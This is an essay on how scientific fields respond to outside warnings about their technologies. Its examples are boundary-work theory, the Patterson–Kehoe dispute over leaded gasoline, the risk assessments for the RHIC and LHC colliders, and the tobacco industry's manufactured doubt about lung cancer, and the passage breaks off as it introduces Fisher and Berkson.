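# How scientific fields respond to outside warnings about their own technologies

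## What boundary-work is and who counts as an outsider

Sociologists use the term "boundary-work" for efforts by members of a scientific field to draw a public line between real science and something else, in a way that supports their authority, resources or independence. A field here means the researchers and institutions that people recognise at a given time as competent in a science or technology. Boundary-work matters for safety because warnings about a technology often come from people outside the field that builds it. Members of the field can check whether the harm would really happen, but sometimes they reply only that the critic is not competent to speak.

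A dispute over lead is one example. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, sent the journal *Archives of Environmental Health* a long article on lead pollution. He had come to the subject while measuring the age of the earth, when he kept finding more lead in his chemicals, in soil and in ice than theory predicted. He took extraordinary care to keep stray lead out of his laboratory so that he could measure the true amounts. According to *Getting the lead out* (Smith, 2015), the prevailing belief was that nature and industry contributed roughly equal shares. Patterson argued that very little of the lead was natural.

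Robert Kehoe, one of the journal's referees, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from the Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and others. He had also served as medical director of Ethyl, which sold the lead additive in gasoline. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reprints part of his letter to the editor. Kehoe advised the editor to publish Patterson's paper so that Patterson would expose his own faults. He called Patterson's inferences about the natural level of lead in the body "remarkably naive" and described toxicology as a field "of which he is so woefully ignorant". He added that his own group had worked on the physiology for more than thirty years.

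### From defining science to watching scientists define it

Kehoe assumed that toxicology has a boundary and that Patterson was outside it. Philosophers have long tried to define the boundary of science as a whole, which they call the demarcation problem. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the criterion, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some observation could, in principle, refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton instead identified four norms of conduct. Under these norms, scientists share their findings (which Merton called communism), judge claims without regard to who makes them (universalism), keep private interest out of their results (disinterestedness), and practise organized skepticism. By the norm of universalism, Kehoe's remarks about Patterson's background were irrelevant.

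Neither proposal ended the argument, and Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, declared demarcation a pseudo-problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, Laudan saw no hope of finding a criterion that all sciences meet and nothing else does, because scientific methods are so varied. Some philosophers have since revived the problem. Pigliucci, in a reply to Laudan, holds that one can clarify the concept of science without a definition that strict.

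In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the Indiana University sociologist Gieryn (1983) observed that people routinely separate science from non-science without waiting for philosophers to define the difference. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. A good deal of money and authority depends on these decisions. Gieryn therefore asked how scientists describe science in public, which features they pick out, and what they gain by picking those, instead of trying to define science himself.

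### Gieryn's three cases

John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, spent much of the later nineteenth century arguing that Britain should pay for more science. The churches and the engineers stood in his way. The churches still claimed authority over natural events and much of education. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in the 1870s, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. The engineers had built the steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons believed they had done so without help from scientists.

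Tyndall described science as useful and empirical when he argued against religion, but as theoretical and pure when he argued against engineers. He encouraged a proposal to have the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and then compare deaths there before and after, though nobody ran the experiment. But he also said that scientists wanted knowledge while practical men wanted money, and that demanding practical uses of science was like demanding them of Homer's *Iliad*. He advised the government on lighthouses from 1866, but lost to the engineers and resigned in protest in 1882.

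In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists and the anatomists who opposed them both called themselves scientists. Phrenologists taught that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that a larger organ means a stronger faculty, so a skilled person could read character from the bumps on a skull. The anatomists, and allies such as the philosopher William Hamilton, wanted to exclude them from science. They said that George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, had religious and political ambitions that spoiled his judgment, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular audiences instead of people with the training to judge it. Combe replied that the experts had made up their minds in advance, compared himself to Galileo, and told his listeners to look at nature for themselves.

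Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. Hamilton also took measurements, and found it larger in women. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an "exact" one. The anatomists prevailed, and Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic. The British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

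Gieryn's last case is a 1982 dispute over scientific secrecy. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet military was profiting from open American research, and in August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference. In a September report, a National Academy of Sciences panel argued that universities produce basic knowledge, not recipes for hardware. It said the leaks came mainly from equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, so the government should leave university research alone. The panel also hinted that universities needed more money, since American technology and military strength rest on basic science. It thus separated basic research from technology when discussing government control but linked them when discussing funding.

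Gieryn explicitly declined to accuse anyone of "bad faith", and he seems right to. Science is both pure and applied, both theoretical and empirical, so each of these descriptions had some truth in it. Gieryn argues that these tensions within science allow several honest descriptions of it, and that professional interest guides which one a scientist chooses.

### Why an accused field draws the line

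Gieryn identified three occasions on which boundary-work is likely. The first is expansion, when a profession wants authority over ground that another profession holds, as Tyndall did. The second is monopoly, when a group wants to keep authority and resources from rivals who claim the same title, as the anatomists did with Combe. The group usually applies labels such as "pseudo" and "amateur", which turn a rival within the field into an outsider. The third is the protection of autonomy, when members of a profession fend off outside control by blaming others for bad consequences, as the Academy panel did with spies and exporters.

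Protecting autonomy matters most when critics say a field's own technology is harmful. Toxicologists in 1965 had little reason to fear that geochemists would take their jobs, but they and their sponsors had more reason to fear regulation. Gieryn notes that the public often demands regulation of science when scientists produce something people fear. Like the anatomists, Kehoe ruled his critic incompetent, and this served the Academy panel's purpose of keeping control inside the field. Unlike the panel, he did not blame anyone else for the harm.

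Such cases are hard because the people best placed to judge a warning are often those who would lose most if it were true. Needleman reports that for about fifty years nearly all the money for lead research came from industry, and that most of it went to Kehoe, who therefore held most of the data. In 1966 Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of outright poisoning. Kehoe answered that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive", which was quite possibly true.

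Kehoe had drawn another line much earlier, between fact and conjecture. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces it to 1925, when physicians were warning that leaded gasoline would spread lead through the population. Kehoe's rule was that only hard data on the results of exposure should count, not expectations. The rule was partly ordinary scientific caution, but it also meant that the product would stay on sale until somebody demonstrated the injury, and for decades the lead industry paid for almost all the research that could have done so.

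### The line between science and policy

A field can also set a warning aside by saying it isn't science at all. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, extended Gieryn's idea to the agencies that regulate health and environmental risks. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) describes how opponents in a regulatory dispute take apart each other's evidence and expose its uncertainties, and the regulator must then put together a plausible scientific case for acting. Who has the right to make a given choice then depends on whether it counts as "science" or "policy".

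The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied both labels to the same principles. In the 1970s it used these principles to infer from animal tests that a pesticide might cause cancer in people. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, recounts that when the manufacturer Velsicol asked the agency to submit the principles to the National Academy of Sciences for review, the agency stressed that they were policy. In its proceedings against two of Velsicol's pesticides, however, it asked the judge to accept them as facts. Other parties also drew the line between science and policy to suit their own positions. In 1991 the White House budget office, which thought the agency overstated risks, maintained that there was no accepted scientific basis for applying results from test animals to humans.

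It may not be possible to separate science cleanly from policy. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, urged agencies to keep the assessment of risk separate from decisions about what to do, but conceded that policy considerations inevitably affect some choices within an assessment, such as how cautious to be where data are lacking. Someone who rejects a warning as "really about policy" may therefore be describing it accurately without addressing the danger. The label "ethics" can be used in the same way. In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff gives the example of President George W. Bush, who treated the dispute over stem cells as a matter of ethics, where politicians have acknowledged authority, rather than science.

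### Who is outside, and what the field owes them

None of this shows who is right. The Edinburgh anatomists had reputations to protect, a division of academic labour to defend and a religious backlash to fear, but phrenology was false and they were right to keep it out, even though a few of its ideas about the brain survived in later psychology. Gieryn (1998), in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, examined other disputes, including cold fusion, and found no stable criteria that separate science from everything else. That does not make every claim equally good. Boudry, in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, distinguishes two problems that are both called demarcation. One is how to tell sound inquiry from pseudoscience, and the other is how to divide territory between science and respectable neighbours such as philosophy. A critic can be outside a science's territory and still have a good argument.

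Outsiders also differ in how far outside they are. Dissenting insiders are recognised practitioners who break with their colleagues, and they are outsiders only if those colleagues succeed in labelling them as such. Adjacent experts are trained scientists from another discipline. Laypeople have no relevant scientific training, though they may know things about local conditions that the experts do not. Which category a person falls into depends on the exact point in dispute. Patterson was an adjacent expert on what lead does to the body, but he was arguably the best-qualified person in the world to measure how much lead a sample contained, and much of Kehoe's case rested on such measurements.

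A scientist's standing as an outsider can also change. When the National Research Council set up a panel on airborne lead around 1970, it left Patterson off and made Kehoe a consultant. Employees of the companies that made the additive drafted parts of the report. Needleman records that the Academy put Patterson on the next panel, which reported in 1980. He disagreed with the other members and got his own chapter in the report.

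A field can reject a warning by dismissing it or by rebutting it. A dismissal objects to who gave the warning or what kind of claim it is, without addressing the account of the harm. A rebuttal answers that account with a calculation, a measurement or a test. Most replies contain some of each. Kehoe's remarks about ignorance were a dismissal, but he also had a rebuttal. He had travelled to a Mexican village far from any lead industry, found lead in the villagers, and concluded that lead is a normal part of the human body. This would have been a serious objection to Patterson if Kehoe's measurements had been clean, but the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery containing lead, and lead in Kehoe's reagents and laboratory air raised his readings.

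Dismissing an outsider's warning is sometimes reasonable. Nobody has time to test every claim, and a critic's training is some evidence of whether a claim deserves the effort. But it is weak evidence once the critic has explained specifically how the harm would happen, because researchers can then check that explanation.

Any rejected warning therefore raises two questions: was the rejection correct in light of later evidence, and were the reasons for it sound given what people could have known at the time? The answers can differ. A field may reject a false alarm only because it dislikes the person who raised it. It may also reject a true warning after an honest test because the instruments of the day were not good enough.

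It was wrong to reject Patterson's warning about lead. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review from 2022, found that blood lead fell in every country examined as lead was removed from gasoline. In American children the average dropped from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the pre-industrial level at about 0.016 micrograms per decilitre, roughly a thousandth of the 1978 figure, and medical evidence now suggests that no level is safe. Kehoe's reasons for rejecting the warning were of mixed quality. His attack on Patterson's competence was poor, and his own measurements were contaminated. But Patterson had much stronger evidence that lead was everywhere than that ordinary amounts of it made people ill. Even Needleman, who admired Patterson, calls one of his later claims about harm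 inside cells only semi-scientific. In 1965 a toxicologist could fairly have asked for more evidence that ordinary amounts of lead were harmful.

Phrenology was correctly rejected, but some of the reasons were better than others. Hamilton's measurement was a sound reason, but his demand that Combe name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology was a much weaker one, because any new and true claim about the brain might also have failed that test.

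## The case for trusting the field: fears about particle colliders

The Edinburgh anatomists were right about phrenology, and there are good reasons to expect a field to judge its own subject better than its critics do. Its members know more and can often see quickly which measurement would settle an objection. They also check one another, because a physicist can make a reputation by exposing a serious mistake in a colleague's calculation.

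Attention is also limited. Anyone can describe a frightening possibility in an afternoon, but specialists may need most of a year to answer it properly. Many warnings are mistaken, and a field that stopped work for every one would get little done. Someone with no time to study a dispute will therefore probably do better to accept the field's view than to pick the critic who sounds most convincing.

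This advice only helps people who can tell who the experts are, and whether those experts have good reasons for agreeing.

### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson with no reliable opinions on a subject can reasonably choose between two people who both claim expertise in it and contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson might use, each with a weakness.

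- The experts' arguments. A novice cannot check most of the technical premises. The novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, but a practised debater can create that impression without knowing more.
- Agreement from other experts. This adds little if they all took their opinion from the same person.
- Credentials and ratings. Other experts award these, so they too depend on agreement within the field.
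- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies paid for. But both experts may have something to gain, and a novice will struggle to detect a bias that a whole discipline shares.
- Track record. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence, because anyone can check a predicted eclipse on the day. Novices can seldom find out an expert's record, however.

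Agreement is what people usually have in mind when they speak of trusting the science, and Goldman gives an exact condition for when it counts. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and that Y then agrees. Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

The vertical bar means "given that". A disciple who repeats whatever X says fails this condition, since he would agree equally often whether X was right or wrong. A scientist meets it if she ran a separate experiment, or if she searched X's reasoning for mistakes and would have objected to any she found. On this account, a scientific consensus gets its value from mutual criticism. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, but accepts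 that simply counting experts is often a bad idea.

### The fears about RHIC and the LHC

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, before it began operating, Walter Wagner, who had a background in nuclear safety, wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he mentioned another speculative danger, the strangelet. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a legal history of the affair, covers the exchange.

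A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If one were stable and had a negative charge, it would attract nuclei, turn them into more strange matter, and keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth.

Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, Jaffe and Busza, to investigate. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* set out four conditions for a disaster: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last at least for a while, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged. The group thought each condition unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, where cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have caused some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at energies at least as high as those of an older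 accelerator. None of these collisions turned the Moon into strange matter.

The group ruled out black holes because it judged gravity between particles to be far too weak. But according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions. In some newer theories, space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. If one of these theories were right, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was building near Geneva, might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once through a process called Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it.

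In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued to stop the LHC. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) describes Sancho as a Spanish journalist. Otto Rössler, a biochemist at the University of Tübingen well known for his work on chaos theory, argued that black holes would not evaporate and might consume the Earth within years. He supported a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, which declined to halt the machine. Two specialists in gravity, Domenico Giulini and Hermann Nicolai, examined his argument and concluded that he had misunderstood general relativity.

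A federal court in Hawaii threw out the American suit in September 2008, and an appeals court agreed in August 2010. The appeals court based its ruling, which Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces, on whether Wagner had the right to sue. He had to show a "credible threat of harm", and the judges held that speculative fear was not enough. As Johnson explains, no court had ever ruled on the physics, so a novice can learn almost nothing from the rulings about whether the machine was safe.

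### The cosmic-ray argument

CERN asked five physicists, four of them its own, to review the LHC's safety. Their paper, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), based its case on the fact that the same collisions already occur in nature.

They first compared the energies of collider and cosmic-ray collisions. The LHC was designed to collide protons head-on with a combined energy of 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). A cosmic ray hits a proton that is almost at rest, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To match the LHC, the cosmic ray needs an energy of about (14 TeV)² divided by twice the rest energy of a proton, or roughly 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays of about 10²⁰ electronvolts.

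They next calculated how many such cosmic rays have hit the Earth. Each square centimetre of its surface receives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per second. The Earth's surface area is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and its age is 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ over its planned life, so cosmic rays have already produced about 100,000 times as many collisions on Earth as the complete LHC programme would.

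The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays hitting it have produced the equivalent of about a billion collider programmes. With 10¹¹ stars in the galaxy and 10¹¹ similar galaxies in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹ programmes. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives a separate count of 6 × 10²² collisions for the Earth, about twice the safety group's figure.

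But the comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete, because whatever a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, while some of what the LHC creates could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Dangerous objects created by cosmic rays might therefore have passed through the Earth many times without stopping.

Giddings and Mangano spent nine months on this problem. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), they assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking radiation does not happen. A black hole with an electric charge would lose energy as it passed through matter, and the Earth or the Sun would stop it. A neutral one would interact only through gravity. It would probably collide with about one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore no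 evidence that stable, neutral black holes would be harmless.

Giddings and Mangano needed much denser targets for these, so they chose white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of dead stars. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to do harm than the Sun will last. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, yet astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. To favour the critics, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

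Neutron stars, which are denser still, provided a further check. A black hole would consume one within about ten million years, even in theories where it would need 100 billion years to grow inside the Earth. But neutron stars' magnetic fields interfere with incoming cosmic rays, so the calculation had to rely on cosmic rays hitting companion stars or on neutrinos. Giddings and Mangano considered this evidence good but not certain.

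The safety group also had new evidence on strangelets. By 2008 RHIC had run for several years, and the particles it produced matched those expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would break up at a small fraction of that temperature. The group compared the chance of making a strangelet to that of making an ice cube in a furnace, and calculated that strangelets were even less likely to form at the LHC than at RHIC.

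### How small a risk is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, thought the early RHIC assessments had treated risk carelessly. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) wrote one of them, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They reasoned that if collisions in space made dangerous strangelets, these would end up in stars and blow them up. They calculated from the rarity of supernovae that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life was at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, and concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

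Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this ceiling by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven panel's report described a much higher ceiling, about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although the same multiplication gives 600,000 deaths. The panel withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised case.

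These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. The panel replied that it had always relied mainly on theory, which in its view ruled out a disaster even without evidence from the Moon. Kent allowed that this argument might be defensible, but officials and the public had first heard a different one. He wanted society to agree on acceptable risk limits in advance, with the involvement of experts who had no stake in the experiment. He suggested a limit well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, based on a comparison with British rules on nuclear waste.

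### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general difficulty. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose that P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the experts' argument is sound, is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The first term is then about 10⁻⁹, and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

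A smaller figure from the experts barely changes the total risk. CERN's physicists published no odds for a black-hole disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If we replace one in a billion with that number and keep the same two guesses about error, the total is still one in a million.

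One in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance that a paper has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals which implies that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that the best ones do. They also give an example from collider research, where Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw after RHIC had run for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using when the Earth formed relative to other planets, and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

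For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is, must then stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality were flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They did not think anyone had shown this, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the safety report.

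A mistake in a safety argument is not in itself a reason to think that the critics were right or that a black hole would destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how likely a disaster would be if the argument were unsound (P(X|not A)). They also commend Giddings and Mangano for arranging several arguments in layers, so that one can still hold when another fails. A disaster would require that extra dimensions let the LHC make black holes, that the black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate through Hawking radiation, and that the white-dwarf calculation is wrong. Theory suggests that black holes lose their charge through much the same quantum effects that make them evaporate, so it is hard to see how they could do one without the other.

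Suppose, for illustration, that those four conditions have chances of one in 100, one in 100, one in 10 and one in 1,000, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 10⁻⁸, which by Kent's method still means 65 expected deaths. With these numbers, the layers greatly reduce the risk but do not meet his standard.

### Why the physicists had the better case

Most of Goldman's list would have been of limited help to a novice in 2008. Nearly all physicists agreed that the LHC was safe, but CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and Johnson points out that every potential expert witness had a personal stake. Rössler was a professor, so credentials alone did not settle the matter. Nobody had a track record of correctly predicting a global catastrophe.

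That left the arguments, and the physicists' were much stronger. They granted the least plausible assumption in the critics' account of the harm and worked out what else would be true if the danger were real. They found that white dwarfs would not last as long as they do. The physicists also examined the weak point in their own cosmic-ray argument and repaired it in public, where other specialists could check the work. This rebuttal deserved belief whatever anyone thought of Wagner's qualifications.

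The fear that the LHC would destroy the Earth was a false alarm. Confidence in that conclusion comes from astronomical evidence. The machine's safe operation is only weak evidence, because the Earth would most likely have survived even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

In 1999, physicists were right that RHIC would not make a dangerous black hole, but their reasons were less good. The theory behind their confidence soon changed, and some of their early statements about acceptable risk were indefensible. Kent and Ord and colleagues showed that a laboratory should not decide alone how much risk to impose on everyone else, or treat its own calculation as infallible, though they gave no reason to believe in dangerous strangelets or stable black holes.

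## The case for suspecting the field: smoking and lung cancer

The physicists who judged the Large Hadron Collider safe wanted it to run, but this did little harm because other specialists could check their calculations. With many technologies, outsiders cannot make such checks. The people who would lose from a warning may own the data, pay for the research and decide how much proof is enough, as Kehoe did with lead.

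Goldman's condition for when agreement counts as evidence also applies to denials. A denial is evidence against a warning only if the denial would have been less likely had the warning been true. If a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, the public learns nothing about its safety from the claim.

A stake in a product can affect research even if the company doesn't lie. Whoever pays for research usually chooses the questions. A scientist who has spent twenty years on a product will not want to find that it kills people, and a manufacturer that admits a harm risks lawsuits.

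A stake also affects how much proof a person wants. Suppose that acting on a false warning costs C, and that ignoring a true one costs H. If the warning has probability p of being true, acting is better when pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + H).

If the harm H is nine times the cost of acting C, the public should act once the probability passes 10%. By the same formula, a manufacturer that would pay the whole cost of acting but suffer only a tenth of the harm should wait until the probability passes 53%. At a probability of 30%, the manufacturer could sincerely think the evidence too weak to act on while the public had good reason to act.

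Research on second-hand smoke suggests that funding can have a large effect on conclusions. According to Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, early studies with ties to the tobacco industry overwhelmingly concluded that second-hand smoke was harmless. Barnes and Bero (1998) compared 106 review articles. Of the reviews whose authors had industry ties, 94% concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest.

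### The studies of 1950

In England and Wales, doctors attributed 612 deaths to lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Some of the increase came from better diagnosis, but probably not all of it. The main suspected causes were tobacco and polluted air, including car exhaust and dust from tarred roads.

Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, tested both with a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Twenty London hospitals told them about cancer patients. For each lung cancer patient, interviewers also questioned a patient without cancer of the same sex, in the same five-year age group and, where possible, in the same hospital. This gave 709 pairs, 649 of them men. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year.

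Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 647 had smoked and 2 had not. Of the 649 men without cancer, 622 had smoked and 27 had not. The odds that a man with lung cancer was a smoker were therefore 647 to 2, or 323.5, and the odds for a man without cancer were 622 to 27, or 23.0. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

(647 / 2) ÷ (622 / 27) ≈ 14.

When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so the figure suggests that smokers were about 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. It is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers, and would have been 7 if there had been four. But Doll and Hill calculated that chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in a million. They also found that the risk rose with the amount smoked. Among the men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared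 with 13.5% of the others.

In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had published a similar study a few months earlier. As Doll and Hill summarise it, only 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other hospital patients after adjusting for age. These percentages give an odds ratio of about 13.

Doll and Hill looked hard for mistakes in their own work. Their interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer and might have pressed them harder about smoking. However, 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, they should have recorded heavy smoking for these patients too, but the recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

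An association could also arise if lung cancer made people smoke, or if something else caused both. Doll and Hill ruled out the first explanation because the patients had taken up smoking long before they fell ill. They could not think of any common cause that would lead someone to smoke and then produce a tumour 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in lung cancer, though they could not say which substance in the smoke was responsible.

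Many doctors doubted the link between smoking and lung cancer before the tobacco companies had organised any campaign against it. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, quotes Doll's surprise at the "great reluctance" of most cancer researchers and physicians to accept the result. Ernest Kennaway had already pointed to cigarettes in the 1940s, on the basis of statistical correlations. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the British response to smoking, his work carried little weight because people did not then regard statistics as a legitimate way to explain a disease. The industry later made use of this distinction between statistics and real medical science.

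### The companies' answer

In late 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice had produced cancers. That December the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with John W. Hill, whose firm, Hill & Knowlton, was the most influential in American public relations. Hill had quit smoking for his health about ten years earlier.

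Hill advised the companies against simply declaring cigarettes safe or attacking researchers personally. According to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, he saw that the public would distrust advertising as self-interested, while science had a reputation for being disinterested. His staff therefore looked for scientists who doubted the link, especially those who were "critical of statistical methods" or had another theory of what causes cancer. The 2024 review *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how Hill persuaded the executives that supporting science was better than shunning it.

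On 4 January 1954 the companies placed a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in more than 400 newspapers. They said that the mouse experiments were not conclusive and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They added that the statistics could equally well implicate many other features of modern life. They accepted the public's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, to be led by a respected scientist and advised by a board with no interest in the cigarette trade.

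The scientist was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Little had bred mice for cancer research and thought that heredity largely determined who got the disease. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of the sugar industry's internal papers, identifies his associate director as Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of a research foundation that sugar companies set up in 1943. Much of the tobacco committee's money went to general cancer research, which could truthfully be described as science but left the question about cigarettes open for as long as it continued.

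The complaint that the case against smoking was "mere statistics" spread well beyond the advertisement. In a September 1954 *Billboard* report, reprinted by UNC Libraries, the writer Donald Cooley observed that cigarette consumption and men's lung cancer deaths had both risen more than fourfold, but that the price of coffee had also risen, from 30 cents a pound to $1.20.

This objection is fair against a comparison of two rising lines on a chart, but not against Doll and Hill, who compared people living in the same years and facing the same coffee prices, and found that those with lung cancer had smoked more.

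The demand for laboratory proof had a similar weakness. After Wynder and Graham compared patients, critics asked for an experiment. They then did one, and the companies replied that it was only on mice. An experiment on people would have meant assigning teenagers to smoke for decades, which no one would do. Someone who rejected both the patient comparisons and the mouse experiment could therefore keep saying there was no proof, whether or not smoking caused lung cancer.

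### Manufactured doubt

Historians use the term "manufactured doubt" for this kind of campaign, in which a party that would lose from action deliberately exaggerates scientific uncertainty. Robert Proctor, a historian of science at Stanford, made it a central example of what he calls agnotology, the study of how people produce and preserve ignorance. The best-known evidence is a 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson that contains the words "doubt is our product".

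Brandt's *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) argues that the campaign worked by giving academic scientists financial ties to the industry, so that the resulting dispute looked like an ordinary one between experts. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the method through later disputes involving a few of the same scientists. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* likewise treats the tobacco campaign as a model for other industries. The makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also ran a campaign.

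In 2006 the US government won a civil fraud case against the tobacco companies. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) found that in the 1950s the companies had begun denying a link between smoking and disease that they acknowledged in their internal documents. An appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

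Kessler also found that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964, so a company could have said honestly in 1954 that experts disagreed. Companies were dishonest in telling customers less than their own staff believed, but outsiders could not see that at the time. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research based on the industry's internal documents to 1995. For the first forty years, people had to base their distrust on the companies' obvious financial interest, without proof of bad faith.

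### Fisher and Berkson

The companies did not invent all the doubts they publicised. Two of the ablest critics were eminent statisticians who had reasons of their own.

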